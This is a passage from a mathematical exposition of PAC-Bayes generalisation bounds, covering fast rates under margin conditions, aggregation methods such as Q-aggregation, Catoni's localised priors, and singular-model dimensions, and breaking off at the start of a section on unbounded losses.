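A rough calculation gives the rate. Let Δ be the excess risk of the posterior. The allowance for chance is about (λ/n)KΔ^(1/κ) and the complexity cost is (log M)/λ. With the best λ, their sum is of order √(KΔ^(1/κ)(log M)/n). Setting this equal to Δ and solving gives

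Δ ≈ ( K (log M)/n )^(κ/(2κ−1)).

The rate in n is therefore n^(−κ/(2κ−1)), which is 1/n when κ = 1 and approaches 1/√n as κ grows.

Intermediate values of κ arise naturally when the label probability crosses 1/2 gradually. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and an input x has label 1 with probability x. The best classifier predicts 1 above the threshold 1/2. Moving the threshold by s creates disagreement on a fraction s of inputs, but the excess risk is only s², because both labels are almost equally likely near the threshold. The expected squared relative loss is thus the square root of the excess risk, so κ = 2 and the rate is n^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying the sample size by 100 divides this bound by about 22, compared with 10 at the slow rate and 100 at the fast rate.

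Tsybakov's form of the margin condition covers such cases. It requires that the label probability lie within t of 1/2 with probability at most a constant times t^q. If the class contains the optimal classifier, this implies the weaker Bernstein condition with κ = (1 + q)/q. In the threshold example, q = 1.

Catoni's 2007 monograph contains PAC-Bayes oracle inequalities with these intermediate rates for classification. The rates are minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a faster rate on the worst distribution that satisfies the condition. Lecué proved in *Optimal oracle inequality for aggregation of classifiers under low noise condition* that a method based on exponential weights attains the optimal remainder, ((log M)/n)^(κ/(2κ−1)), when it combines M classifiers. Lecué also used this method to build a classifier that adapts to the margin, so the learner doesn't need to know κ.

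All of this assumes bounded losses. For unbounded losses, Grünwald and Mehta (2016) use both a central condition and a witness condition in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*.

### Near-ties between distant hypotheses

In the earlier example, one classifier always outputs 0, the other always outputs 1, and 50.5% of the labels are 1. The classifiers disagree on every input, so the squared relative loss is always 1, while the excess risk of the worse classifier is 0.01. The Bernstein condition holds, but with K = 100. For n = 10,000, the theorem gives a bound of 0.028, which exceeds the largest possible excess risk of 0.01.

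In a finite class with a single best hypothesis, the condition always holds for some K. If Δ is the smallest excess risk among the others, K = C²/Δ is enough, but this constant may still be too large to help. *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates* (2014) notes the same problem in earlier bounds, whose constants tend to infinity as the data distribution approaches one with several distinct minimisers. An exact tie for best violates the condition, although choosing any of the tied hypotheses gives zero excess risk. The difficult case is a gap Δ of about 1/√n, which is large enough to matter but too small to detect reliably. K is then of order √n, so K/n is of order 1/√n.

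Audibert (2007), in *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule*, constructed classes of M functions for which every learner that outputs a member of the class has expected excess risk of at least a constant times √((log M)/n) on some distribution. The result covers squared error and several other convex losses. It applies even if the learner adds a penalty to empirical risk minimisation or draws the function at random.

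The difficult distribution in this lower bound changes with n. On any fixed distribution, a finite class eventually becomes easy. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, show that for squared error between 0 and 1 the empirical risk minimiser has exactly zero excess risk with probability at least

1 − M exp(−nΔ²/8).

For the two constant classifiers, whose squared error equals their 0-1 loss, this guarantees the right choice with probability 0.95 only with about 300,000 examples or more, so a learner with 10,000 examples has no such guarantee.

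### Averaging predictions under squared error

The proof for strongly convex losses fails here at the step R(m) ≥ R*, because the midpoint m of the two constants, which predicts 0.5 everywhere, is not in the class. Under squared error, the midpoint has risk 0.25 and the better constant has risk 0.495. A learner that can predict outside the class can exploit this difference.

Averaging predictions reduces the risk by their variance. When the learner is uncertain between two distant hypotheses, this variance is large and can exceed the extra risk from putting weight on the worse one, so the averaged predictor can have negative excess risk. A randomised predictor gets no such reduction, so it remains subject to Audibert's lower bound.

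The progressive mixture rule was the first method known to use this well enough to achieve a rate of (log M)/n without a Bernstein condition. It computes the average prediction under a Gibbs posterior based on the first i examples, for each i from 0 to n, and then averages those n + 1 predictors. The proof comes from sequential prediction. Used to predict each example from the ones before it, these averages have a total squared error at most 2 log M above that of the best hypothesis, when predictions and labels lie between 0 and 1. It follows that

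expected excess risk ≤ 2 (log M)/(n + 1).

Whether the extra averaging over i was necessary remained open for years. Guillaume Lecué and Shahar Mendelson asked in 2013 whether a single average under the Gibbs posterior from the full sample would do. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, proved that it does. Their bound is

expected excess risk ≤ T (log M)/(n + 1) for every T ≥ 4,

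where T = n/λ. The choice T = 4 corresponds to λ = n/4.

The proof starts from n + 1 examples and leaves out one at a time. By symmetry, the expected risk of a predictor trained on n examples equals its expected loss on the example left out. Leaving out an example multiplies each hypothesis's weight by exp(loss/T) before rescaling, where the loss is on that example, so weight shifts towards hypotheses that do badly on it. This shift tends to increase the loss, but averaging the predictions reduces it, and for T ≥ 4 the reduction is at least as large as the increase. So the averaged predictor's loss on the omitted example is at most the average loss of the hypotheses under the full-sample weights. By the Gibbs posterior's minimising property, the sum of these average losses over all n + 1 examples is at most T log M above the smallest total loss of any hypothesis.

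The rate is no longer optimal if the temperature T is too low or too high. If T is below some constant, the weights behave like empirical risk minimisation. If T grows with n, the weights remain too even.

Averaging does not always help. Van Erven and colleagues show that, under their conditions for fast rates, predicting from outside the class brings no inherent gain in rate if the best hypothesis in the class is also the best among all mixtures. For the 0-1 loss, a weighted vote between the two constants is still one of the constants, so averaging cannot help in that example.

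### Keeping the fast rate with high probability

These results concern expected excess risk, and they can hide bad samples. Consider the two constants under squared error with n = 10,000 and T = 4. If the sample contains S more ones than zeros, the Gibbs posterior gives the constant 1 a weight of

w = 1/(1 + exp(−S/4)),

and the averaged predictor has excess risk 0.01(1 − w) − w(1 − w). S has mean 100 and standard deviation 100. In the few samples where S is close to zero, the predictor hedges and beats both constants by as much as 0.245. These gains bring the expected excess risk down to about −0.008. But in about 8% of samples, zeros lead by 40 or more. The posterior then puts almost all its weight on the wrong constant, and the excess risk is close to 0.01. The bound in expectation, 4(log 2)/10,001, is only 0.0003.

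Audibert proved that progressive mixtures have the same weakness, even with only two functions. For every sufficiently large n, there is a distribution and an ε > 0 such that, with probability at least ε, the excess risk is at least a constant times √(log(e/ε)/n). The construction again uses two opposite constants and labels that slightly favour one of them. Audibert considers samples in which the less likely label becomes more frequent early on and remains so. Most of the Gibbs posteriors computed from initial parts of such a sample concentrate on the wrong constant, so averaging them does not help. These samples are rare, but still likely enough to rule out a high-probability bound of order (log(M/ε))/n. Audibert points out that such fluctuations matter in finance, where a bank must hold larger reserves if its possible losses are larger.

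Audibert also found the first remedy, the star algorithm. It mixes the empirical risk minimiser with one other hypothesis, choosing the hypothesis and the weights to minimise the mixture's empirical risk. With squared error, this achieves the rate (log M)/n both in expectation and with high probability. Searching over all mixtures of the M hypotheses would work less well, because that larger class is harder to learn when M is large.

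Q-aggregation, a later method, searches over all mixtures but gives only partial credit for the benefits of averaging. It chooses the weights ρ that minimise

½ r(f_ρ) + ½ E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] + (β/n) E_{θ∼ρ}[ log(1/π(θ)) ],

where f_ρ is the averaged predictor and β is a sufficiently large constant. For squared error, the first two terms equal the average empirical risk minus half of the variance of the predictions on the training inputs. The learner therefore has an explicit reason to hedge between hypotheses that disagree. According to *Optimal learning with Q-aggregation* (2013), with probability at least 1 − ε the resulting predictor satisfies

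R(f_ρ) ≤ min over θ of { R(θ) + (β/n) log(1/π(θ)) } + 2β log(1/ε)/n.

With a uniform prior this is the optimal (log M)/n, and other priors can favour some hypotheses, as in PAC-Bayes bounds.

For the two constants and a uniform prior, Q-aggregation gives the constant 1 a weight of 2q − 1/2, where q is the proportion of ones in the sample. The weight is 0.51 if q is 0.505, and 0.496 in a misleading sample where q is 0.498. So the predictor stays close to 0.5 in both cases and beats both constants by about 0.245.

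The optimisation can require little computation. *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation* (2012) shows that a greedy algorithm that adds one hypothesis at a time reaches the optimal order after two steps. Further steps improve the constant. The star algorithm resembles the two-step version but cannot be extended in the same way, because further steps would move it towards the mixture of all M hypotheses that best fits the training data.

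The Q-aggregation paper by Høgsgaard and colleagues compares these methods on finite classes under squared error. It considers the two kinds of (log M)/n guarantee, and also whether the expected excess risk falls exponentially in n for each fixed distribution.

| Method | (log M)/n in expectation | (log(M/ε))/n with high probability | Exponential rate on each fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
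| Empirical risk minimisation | no | no | yes |
| Average under the Gibbs posterior | yes | no | yes |
| Progressive mixture | yes | no | no |
| Bernstein online aggregation | yes | yes | no |
| Star algorithm | yes | yes | no |
| Q-aggregation | yes | yes | yes |

Bernstein online aggregation also averages predictors from successive parts of the sample, but its weights give better high-probability guarantees. Methods that average this way cannot match the exponential rate, because early predictors based on little data keep some influence. For infinite classes, Høgsgaard and colleagues found cases where one method achieves the optimal worst-case rate and another achieves the exponential rate, but no single method achieves both.

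### One randomised predictor for several groups

A predictor with low overall risk can still do badly on part of the population. In multi-group learning, the learner must control excess risk on many, possibly overlapping, groups of inputs at once. On each group g, the learner is compared with the hypothesis that is best on that group, so different groups usually have different targets. A group that contains a fraction P(g) of the population contributes only about nP(g) examples.

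Training separately on each region of inputs that belong to exactly the same groups works poorly when there are many groups, because the regions become small. In 2022 Christopher Tosh and Daniel Hsu adapted a method from sequential prediction to get excess risk on each group of order √(log(MG)/(nP(g))) for M hypotheses and G groups. They obtained fast rates only when each group had a perfect hypothesis, and they needed a different algorithm for that case.

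Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, obtained the fast rate from a single algorithm under a Bernstein condition for the group. With high probability, the excess risk on a group that satisfies the condition is of order

log(MG)/(nP(g)),

up to terms in log log n. On other groups the slow rate still holds, and the learner need not know which groups are which. With 1,000 hypotheses, 50 groups and 10,000 examples, a group that contains 5% of the population has about 500 examples. Ignoring constants, the slow rate is then 0.147 and the fast rate 0.022.

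The algorithm assigns a weight to every pair of a hypothesis and a group. It processes the training examples in order, and on each one it uses only the pairs whose group contains that example. For a new input, it averages the weights from all rounds, using only the pairs whose group contains that input, and draws a hypothesis from the resulting distribution. The predictor is therefore randomised, and its distribution can vary with the input.

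As in the PAC-Bayes theorem, the rate is fast because the excess risk appears under a square root in its own upper bound. Sun and colleagues use a sequential method whose total loss on a group exceeds that of the group's best hypothesis by at most about the square root of the summed squared relative losses. The Bernstein condition bounds those squares by a constant times the excess risk. If x is the total excess risk over the group's examples, this gives a bound of the form x ≤ a√x + b, so x is at most of order a² + b, which grows only logarithmically with n.

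Their condition holds with constant 1/(2β) if the class contains a classifier that is optimal on the group and the label probabilities there differ from 1/2 by at least β. For labels flipped with probability p, the constant is again 1/(1 − 2p). The condition also holds if every competing hypothesis is worse than the group's best one by a fixed amount in every region with constant group membership.

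A Bernstein condition on each hypothesis separately does not guarantee a faster rate, because the predictor can mix hypotheses differently in different regions. Gains in one region can then offset losses in another, so that the average relative loss is small while the average of its square is large. Sun and colleagues constructed classification problems in which every hypothesis satisfies a Bernstein condition with constant 6 and the best hypothesis on each group is strictly better than the others on that group as a whole. For any learner, including a randomised one, there is at least one of these problems where, with probability at least 0.28, the excess risk on some group g is at least 1/(14√(nP(g))).

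## Catoni's localised priors

The fast-rate theorem gives the same bound for the 1,000 classifiers, 2 max(2K, C)(log 1,000)/n, whether the other 999 are nearly as accurate as θ* or guess at random. If they guess at random, the chance that any of them matches θ* on 100 training examples is below 3%, by the earlier calculation for ties. Yet even with 10,000 examples, the bound still contains the full log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. This factor comes from the uniform prior, which puts 99.9% of its weight on classifiers that the data quickly rule out.

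Catoni's localised priors reduce this cost without setting aside part of the sample to train a prior.

### A prior that nobody can compute

For β ≥ 0, the localised prior is

π_β(θ) = exp(−βR(θ)) π(θ) / E_{θ′∼π}[ exp(−βR(θ′)) ].

The localised prior has the form of a Gibbs posterior, with the true risk in place of the empirical risk. Setting β = 0 gives π, and increasing β moves weight towards hypotheses with low risk. If π is uniform over θ* and 999 hypotheses that predict by coin flip, θ* has half of the weight at β = 23.

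Nobody can compute π_β, because R is unknown, but it is a legitimate prior. The PAC-Bayes proof requires only that the prior not depend on the training sample, and π_β depends on the distribution of the examples, not on the sample. A certificate that contained π_β would be useless, but an oracle inequality need not be computable, since it already contains the unknown R*. The algorithm is still the Gibbs posterior ρ̂ built from the ordinary prior π.

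Localised priors also show where the waste in the ordinary bound arises. With the best comparison distribution, the fast-rate bound equals 2/λ times

−log E_{θ∼π}[ exp(−λ(R(θ) − R*)) ] = ∫_0^λ E_{θ∼π_γ}[R(θ) − R*] dγ,

an identity that Catoni uses repeatedly. The integrand is the average excess risk under the localised prior π_γ, which is largest when γ is small. In the coin-flip example λ is 3,000, but practically all of the 6.9 comes from values of γ below 40.

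### The localised oracle inequality

Alquier gives a short proof for bounded losses that satisfy the Bernstein condition with constant K. It starts from the inequality behind the fast-rate theorem, which holds for each fixed θ when λ = n/max(2K, C):

E_S[ exp( λ[ ½(R(θ) − R*) − (r(θ) − r(θ*)) ] ) ] ≤ 1.

Average this over π_β instead of π, then apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula and Jensen's inequality. For the Gibbs posterior ρ̂,

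½ E_S[ E_{θ∼ρ̂}[R(θ)] − R* ] ≤ E_S[ E_{θ∼ρ̂}[r(θ)] − r(θ*) + KL(ρ̂‖π_β)/λ ].

Writing out the definition of π_β shows how the new divergence differs from the old one:

KL(ρ‖π_β) = KL(ρ‖π) + β( E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] − R* ) + log E_{θ∼π}[ exp(−β(R(θ) − R*)) ].

The second term on the right is never negative, and the third is never positive. The second term is β times the excess risk, so we can move it to the left side of the inequality, where it reduces the coefficient from ½ to ½ − β/λ. The third term does not depend on ρ. What remains on the right is

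E_S[ E_{θ∼ρ̂}[r(θ)] − r(θ*) + KL(ρ̂‖π)/λ ] + (1/λ) log E_{θ∼π}[ exp(−β(R(θ) − R*)) ].

The unknown prior has disappeared from the part that depends on the posterior, and ρ̂ minimises that part as before. We can therefore replace ρ̂ on the right with any fixed ρ and average over samples. Using the expansion again in reverse turns the right side into

(1 − β/λ)( E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] − R* ) + KL(ρ‖π_β)/λ.

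With β = λ/4, the coefficients are ¼ on the left and ¾ on the right. Multiplying by 4 gives

expected excess risk ≤ inf over ρ of { 3( E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] − R* ) + 4 max(2K, C) KL(ρ‖π_{λ/4})/n }.

Other values of β work if ½ − β/λ is positive. Before rounding to ½, the exact condition is K g(λC/n) λ/n + β/λ < 1. Alquier's text has a minus sign before β/λ, which must be a misprint, because both terms reduce the coefficient on the left.

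With the best ρ, the localised bound is

(4/λ) ∫_{λ/4}^λ E_{θ∼π_γ}[R(θ) − R*] dγ.

In the ordinary bound, the integral starts at 0 and is multiplied by 2/λ. Localisation therefore removes the part of the integral where poor hypotheses dominate, but it makes the constant larger.

### What the 1,000 classifiers gain

For a finite class with a uniform prior, take a point mass on θ* as the comparison distribution. Its excess risk is zero, and its divergence from the localised prior gives

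expected excess risk ≤ (4/λ) log Σ_θ exp( −(λ/4)(R(θ) − R*) ).

The sum counts θ* as 1 and every other hypothesis as a fraction that shrinks exponentially with its excess risk. Suppose that each of the other 999 classifiers is at least 0.02 worse than θ*. With 20% label noise and 10,000 examples, λ = 3,000 and λ/4 = 750, so each inferior classifier adds at most exp(−15) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷. The sum is at most 1.0003, and the bound is

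(4/3,000) × 0.0003 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷.

The ordinary fast-rate bound for the same algorithm on the same problem is about 0.005, more than 10,000 times as large. The true expected excess risk is smaller still. If all the inferior classifiers are exactly 0.02 worse, the method used earlier to bound their posterior weight shows that this risk is below 10⁻¹⁸.

Localisation gains much less when many hypotheses are nearly as good as θ*. Suppose that 499 of the classifiers are 0.002 worse than θ* and the other 500 are 0.02 worse. The ordinary bound, with the best comparison distribution, is 0.0041. The localised bound with β = λ/4 is 0.0052, because the larger constant outweighs the smaller integral. Since β appears only in the proof, we can choose it freely, and the best value, about 120, gives 0.0038. The gain is small because excluding the 500 worst classifiers reduces log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 by at most log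 2 ≈ 0.7, and the other 499 are hard to distinguish from θ* at this sample size.

### Catoni's dimension and the factor log n

In a continuous class there are always hypotheses slightly worse than θ*, so what matters is how fast the average excess risk under π_β falls as β grows. Catoni measures this with a dimension,

d = sup over β > 0 of β · E_{θ∼π_β}[R(θ) − R*].

If d is finite, the average excess risk under π_β is at most d/β for every β. Taking ρ = π_{λ/4} in the localised inequality makes the divergence zero and leaves 3 × d/(λ/4), so

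expected excess risk ≤ 12 d max(2K, C)/n.

The factor log n has gone. In the ordinary bound it comes from integrating d/γ from small values of γ up to λ, which gives

(2d/λ) log(eCλ/d).

The localised integral runs only from λ/4 to λ, where d/γ integrates to d log 4 for any sample size. Using this exact value instead of the convenient choice ρ = π_{λ/4} also improves the constant from 12 to 4 log 4 ≈ 5.5.

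For d = 10 and K = C = 1, the ordinary bound is 0.029 with 10,000 examples and 0.00047 with a million. At the same sample sizes, the localised bound is 0.024 and 0.00024 with constant 12, and 0.011 and 0.00011 with constant 5.5. Even in this favourable setting, the logarithm made the bound larger by only a small factor. Without the Bernstein condition, as Alquier notes, localisation similarly improves the slow rate from √(d log n/n) to √(d/n).

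The dimension d is often half the number of parameters. Suppose the excess risk is (a/2)‖θ − θ*‖² in p coordinates and the prior is roughly constant near θ*. For large β, π_β is then close to a Gaussian with variance 1/(aβ) in each coordinate. Each coordinate contributes 1/(2β) to the average excess risk, so d is about p/2. In physics, the same calculation gives the equipartition of energy. If the risk instead rises linearly in each coordinate, as |θ_j − θ*_j|, each contributes 1/β and d is p. A prior centred far from θ* increases d. For a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ, d is at most p/2 + ‖θ*‖²/(8σ²) in the quadratic case.

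Catoni's dimension d is closely related to the exponent D in the prior-mass condition, which requires hypotheses with excess risk at most δ to have prior probability at least (δ/c)^D. If this probability is exactly proportional to δ^D, the excess risk under π_β has a gamma distribution with mean D/β, so d = D. In the quadratic example, the hypotheses with excess risk at most δ form a ball with radius proportional to √δ. Its volume is proportional to δ^(p/2), so the dimension is again p/2.

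A finite dimension is in general stronger than the prior-mass condition. The prior-mass condition only sets a lower limit on how much weight lies near θ*. It controls the whole integral from 0 to λ, which is enough for the ordinary bound of order (D log n)/n. A finite dimension controls the integrand at every γ, as the localised bound requires, so it also rules out priors whose mass jumps sharply at some distances from θ*.

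*Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression* (Flynn, 2025) uses the same device beyond bounded losses. In Gaussian process regression, the prior is a distribution over functions, and the posterior at the training inputs is Gaussian. A PAC-Bayes bound with the usual prior contains the information gain, half the log determinant of I + ηK_n, where K_n is the prior covariance matrix at the training inputs and η acts as an inverse temperature. The information gain can grow faster than the effective dimension in the optimal rates by a factor of log n. Flynn replaced the prior with a Gibbs distribution at a lower learning rate β. The bound then contains the difference between the information gains at η and β, which grows at the same rate as the effective dimension if β is a fixed fraction of η. For fixed inputs and sub-Gaussian noise, Flynn obtained minimax-optimal rates without the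 extra logarithms.

### The average posterior and mutual information

Localised priors approximate an ideal prior that Catoni identified for bounds in expectation. Let ρ̄ be the average of the posterior ρ over all training samples. Splitting log(ρ/π) into log(ρ/ρ̄) + log(ρ̄/π) and averaging gives

E_S[ KL(ρ‖π) ] = E_S[ KL(ρ‖ρ̄) ] + KL(ρ̄‖π).

The first term is the mutual information between the training sample and a hypothesis drawn from the posterior, which measures how much the sample influences the draw. Only the second term depends on the prior. It is zero when π = ρ̄, so the best prior in expectation is the average posterior. When we use a different prior because ρ̄ is unknown, the second term is the resulting increase in the expected divergence.

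The earlier learner that chose between two constant classifiers by majority picked the wrong one in about one sample in six. The divergence from a uniform prior is log 2 ≈ 0.69 on every sample, but the mutual information is about 0.44. With more data, the learner would almost always make the same choice, and the mutual information would approach zero.

Putting the ideal prior into the expectation version of Catoni's simple bound and optimising λ gives

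expected generalisation gap ≤ C √( I/(2n) ),

where I is the mutual information. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, credit Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky with starting the modern interest in bounds of this kind. Alquier regards them as a rediscovery of a simplified form of Catoni's localisation, which most researchers had missed.

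Mutual-information bounds are vacuous for a deterministic algorithm whose output varies continuously with the data, because each posterior is a point mass while ρ̄ is spread out, which makes the mutual information infinite. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also give a counterexample in which most bounds based on KL divergence fail but the method generalises, as algorithmic stability correctly predicts.

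The average posterior, like the risk, is unknown. Catoni guessed that for a Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature λ, it resembles π_β for some β below λ, because averaging over samples spreads the distribution out. In a regular model with λ proportional to n, each posterior has width of order 1/√n, and its centre varies between samples by the same order, so a suitable β is a fixed fraction of λ, as in the theorem.

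### A version that uses only the data

Catoni also found localised bounds that a learner can compute. Let ρ̂_β be the Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature β, which is the empirical counterpart of π_β. Expanding both divergences gives

KL(ρ‖π_β) − KL(ρ‖ρ̂_β) = β E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ) − r(θ)] + log E_{θ∼π}[exp(−βR(θ))] − log E_{θ∼π}[exp(−βr(θ))].

The last logarithm is a convex function of the empirical risks, so by Jensen's inequality its expected value is at least the logarithm before it. On average, then, replacing π_β with ρ̂_β costs at most β times the generalisation gap. The gap is the quantity that we want to bound, and since β is smaller than λ we can move this cost to the other side. For the 0-1 loss and β < n/2, the result in expectation is

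E_S E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] ≤ E_S[ E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] + KL(ρ‖ρ̂_β)/β ] / (1 − 2β/n).

If the learner uses ρ̂_β itself as the posterior, the divergence is zero, and the expected risk is at most 1/(1 − 2β/n) times the expected training error. Catoni shows that the expected risk is also never below the expected training error. For β = n/100, the two therefore differ by at most about 2%, regardless of the size of the class.

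A high-probability version holds with probability at least 1 − ε for all posteriors at once, for any fixed β below 0.48n:

E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] ≤ ( β E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] + KL(ρ‖ρ̂_β) + 2 log(1/ε) ) / ( n[ 2 − exp(β/n) − exp(−2β/n) ] ).

The distribution ρ̂_β replaces the prior here, although it depends on the whole sample. As a result, the log(1/ε) term doubles and the denominator becomes roughly β(1 − 2.5β/n), which limits how large β can usefully be.

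For the 1,000 classifiers, localising the prior loosens the bound. Suppose θ* has a training error of 0.2, every other classifier has at least 0.22, and ε = 0.05. For a point mass on θ*, the smallest value of the localised bound over β is about 0.239, compared with 0.222 from Catoni's simple bound. The KL term falls from 6.9 to about 0.4, but the other terms rise by more. A sharper version in the monograph, with separate values for β and λ, gives about 0.224 at best.

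Alquier knows of no application of the empirical version to neural networks and points out that a user has to calibrate both λ and β.

### Better only for large samples

Catoni warned in the monograph's introduction that its most sophisticated results are generally better only asymptotically, because their longer proofs involve looser constants. Whether a sample is small depends on the ratio of examples to parameters. Catoni expected users with complex data, such as images or speech, to have small samples in this sense, and advised them to try the simplest bounds first. In *PAC-Bayesian Inductive and Transductive Learning*, a preprint of the monograph, Catoni (2006) wrote more bluntly that localised bounds "are not expected to be of great help" in the small-sample case.

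An example from the monograph shows how the balance changes. Without a Bernstein condition, Catoni's localised bound for the Gibbs posterior with the best λ is

expected risk ≤ R* + 4d/n + 2 √( 2dR*/n + 4d²/n² ).

Catoni evaluates the localised bound for d = 10, R* = 0.2 and n = 1,000. The table also includes larger samples and the corresponding bound without localisation.

| Examples n | Ordinary bound on risk | Localised bound on risk |
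|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.348 | 0.373 |
| 10,000 | 0.248 | 0.244 |
| 100,000 | 0.216 | 0.213 |

With 100 examples per dimension localisation makes the bound worse, and with 1,000 it makes it slightly better.

Localisation can also fail when the class is a union of nested models of increasing size and the learner wants to choose among them. A single localised prior over the whole union mixes models of different dimensions, and Catoni's rough calculation suggests that this mixture brings back the logarithm that localisation was supposed to remove. Catoni therefore localises within each model but keeps an ordinary prior over the choice of model.

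### Models with redundant parameters

In the quadratic example, the dimension was half the number of parameters. It can be far smaller than half for models such as neural networks, in which many parameter values represent the same function.

Take a model with two parameters, θ = (u, v), that predicts uvx from an input x. The true function is zero, and the excess risk is (uv)². Any point with u = 0 or v = 0 is optimal, so the best hypotheses form a cross instead of a single point. With a uniform prior on the unit square, the set where (uv)² ≤ δ has probability

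√δ ( 1 + log(1/√δ) ).

The exponent D is therefore 1/2, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the excess risk were u² + v², the probability would be πδ/4 (where π is the number), and D would be 1. At δ = 0.0001, the prior mass is about 0.056 for the redundant model and about 0.00008 for the other, so good predictions are much easier to find with the redundant model.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies such models with algebraic geometry. Its central quantity is the real log canonical threshold, which is defined using the function E_{θ∼π}[(R(θ) − R*)^s] of a complex number s, extended beyond the values where the expectation is finite. The threshold is the distance from zero to the nearest point where this function becomes infinite. If the prior mass is δ^D for δ up to 1, the function is D/(s + D), which becomes infinite at s = −D, so the threshold is the exponent D of the prior-mass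 condition. The threshold is at most half the number of parameters. The order m of the infinity determines logarithmic factors like the one in the example, where m = 2.

Wang and Yang combined this theory with PAC-Bayes bounds. Instead of bounded losses they assume a Bernstein condition on exponential moments. If Z is the relative loss of θ, with mean R(θ) − R*, there must be constants L and b such that

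E[ exp( ω(Z − E[Z]) ) ] ≤ exp( ω² L (R(θ) − R*)/2 ) for |ω| ≤ 1/(2b).

As in the ordinary Bernstein condition, fluctuations must shrink as a hypothesis approaches the best one. Wang and Yang verify this for squared error when predictions are bounded and each label is the optimal function's value plus independent sub-Gaussian noise (noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's). For logistic loss, they verify it only near the optimal function and assume that the label probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

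The condition limits fluctuations in both directions, so the proof can replace the posterior's average empirical risk with a quantity that involves only the true risk. For a Gibbs posterior with λ = ωn, where ω is positive and below both 2/L and 1/(2b), they show that with probability at least 1 − ε the average excess risk is at most

( 2/((1 − ωL/2)λ) ) [ −log E_{θ∼π} exp( −(1 + ωL/2) λ (R(θ) − R*)/2 ) + log(2/ε) ].

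For large n, the first term in the square brackets is D log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant, so the bound is of order (D log n)/n. It is an ordinary bound in Catoni's sense, since the integral behind the logarithm starts at zero. For bounded losses with this kind of prior mass, Catoni's dimension is finite, so localising the prior would remove the log n factor.

Wang and Yang first apply this to matrix completion, the problem of recovering a matrix from a random selection of noisy entries. An online shop, for example, may want to predict how every customer would rate every product. Suppose that the true matrix has d₁ rows, d₂ columns and rank r, and the learner models it as a product of a d₁ × H and an H × d₂ matrix, with H larger than r. If H ≤ d₁ − d₂ + r, then

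D = ( Hd₂ − Hr + d₁r )/2.

With 10,000 customers, 100 products, H = 20 and a true rank of 2, D is 10,980, compared with 101,000 for half the number of parameters. The reduction is largest when the matrix is much longer than it is wide, because most of the larger factor is then redundant.

These figures describe only the coefficient of log n. The bound also contains a constant, which Wang and Yang show is at most of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm. In this example H²(d₁ + d₂) is about 4 million, while D log n is about 150,000 for a million observed entries. The small threshold would therefore improve the explicit bound only for very large samples, unless the true constant is much smaller than its upper limit.

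For networks of ReLU units, which output the positive part of a weighted sum of their inputs, they use an upper bound on D that Shuya Nagayasu and Watanabe had proved. This bound is half the number of parameters in the smallest ReLU network that represents the true function, whatever the size of the fitted network. Suppose the true function is a network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 20 units and one output, which has 241 parameters. If the learner fits a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, it has about a million parameters, but D is at most 120.5.

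The result assumes that the larger network can represent the true function exactly, that the parameters lie in a bounded region where the prior density is positive, and that the learner samples from the exact Gibbs posterior. Its additive constant does not depend on n, but Wang and Yang do not say how it grows with the size of the fitted network. In both applications, D depends on something the learner does not know, either the rank of the true matrix or the size of the smallest network. Like the localised prior, the result can explain why a method does well, but the learner cannot use it to calculate a numerical guarantee.

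## Unbounded losses and misspecified models

Almost all of the bounds so far assume that losses lie between 0 and a constant C. Squared error breaks this assumption when the labels have Gaussian noise, because a label can then be any distance from the prediction. If C is infinite, the term λC²/(8n) in the slow-rate bounds is also infinite, and the fast-rate theorem's choice of λ = n/max(2K, C) is zero.

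The Bernstein condition causes a second problem. The expected square of the relative loss is at least the square of its mean, so the condition implies

(R(θ) − R*)² ≤ K ( R(θ) − R* ),

and no hypothesis can have excess risk above K. In linear regression with unrestricted coefficients, excess risk has no upper limit. The condition then fails for every K, even if the model is correct.

Grünwald and Mehta replaced these assumptions with two conditions. One limits how much worse θ* can do than another hypothesis, and the other limits how much of a bad hypothesis's excess risk can come from rare, very large losses.

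### Log loss and KL divergence

Log loss applies when each hypothesis gives a probability density p_θ(y|x) for the label instead of a single prediction. The loss is −log p_θ(Y|X), which is large when the hypothesis assigns a low density to the observed label. If the densities are Gaussian with a fixed variance s², log loss is squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant.

A model is correct if it contains the true density p. In that case θ* is the hypothesis with density p, and

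R(θ) − R* = E[ log( p(Y|X) / p_θ(Y|X) ) ] = KL(p‖p_θ).

The excess risk is therefore the KL divergence from the true density p to p_θ, averaged over inputs. This divergence compares distributions over labels, whereas KL(ρ‖π) compares distributions over hypotheses. If the model does not contain p (is misspecified), the excess risk is instead KL(p‖p_θ) − KL(p‖p_θ*), where θ* is the hypothesis whose density is closest to p.

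We write the inverse temperature as λ = ηn, where η is the learning rate. Under log loss, the Gibbs posterior multiplies the prior by the likelihood raised to the power η. Statisticians call this generalised Bayes, and η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference.

### Zhang's inequality

In 2006 Tong Zhang proved a PAC-Bayes inequality that needs almost no assumptions about the loss. The earlier proofs began with an upper bound on an exponential moment, which required bounded losses. Zhang's begins with a quantity defined so that no such bound is necessary. Let Z = ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ*) be the relative loss on a random example. The annealed excess risk, a name borrowed from statistical mechanics, is

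A_η(θ) = −(1/η) log E[ exp(−ηZ) ].

Because the examples are independent, every fixed θ satisfies

E_S[ exp( ηn[ A_η(θ) − (r(θ) − r(θ*)) ] ) ] = 1.

The rest of the PAC-Bayes proof is unchanged. For any posterior ρ,

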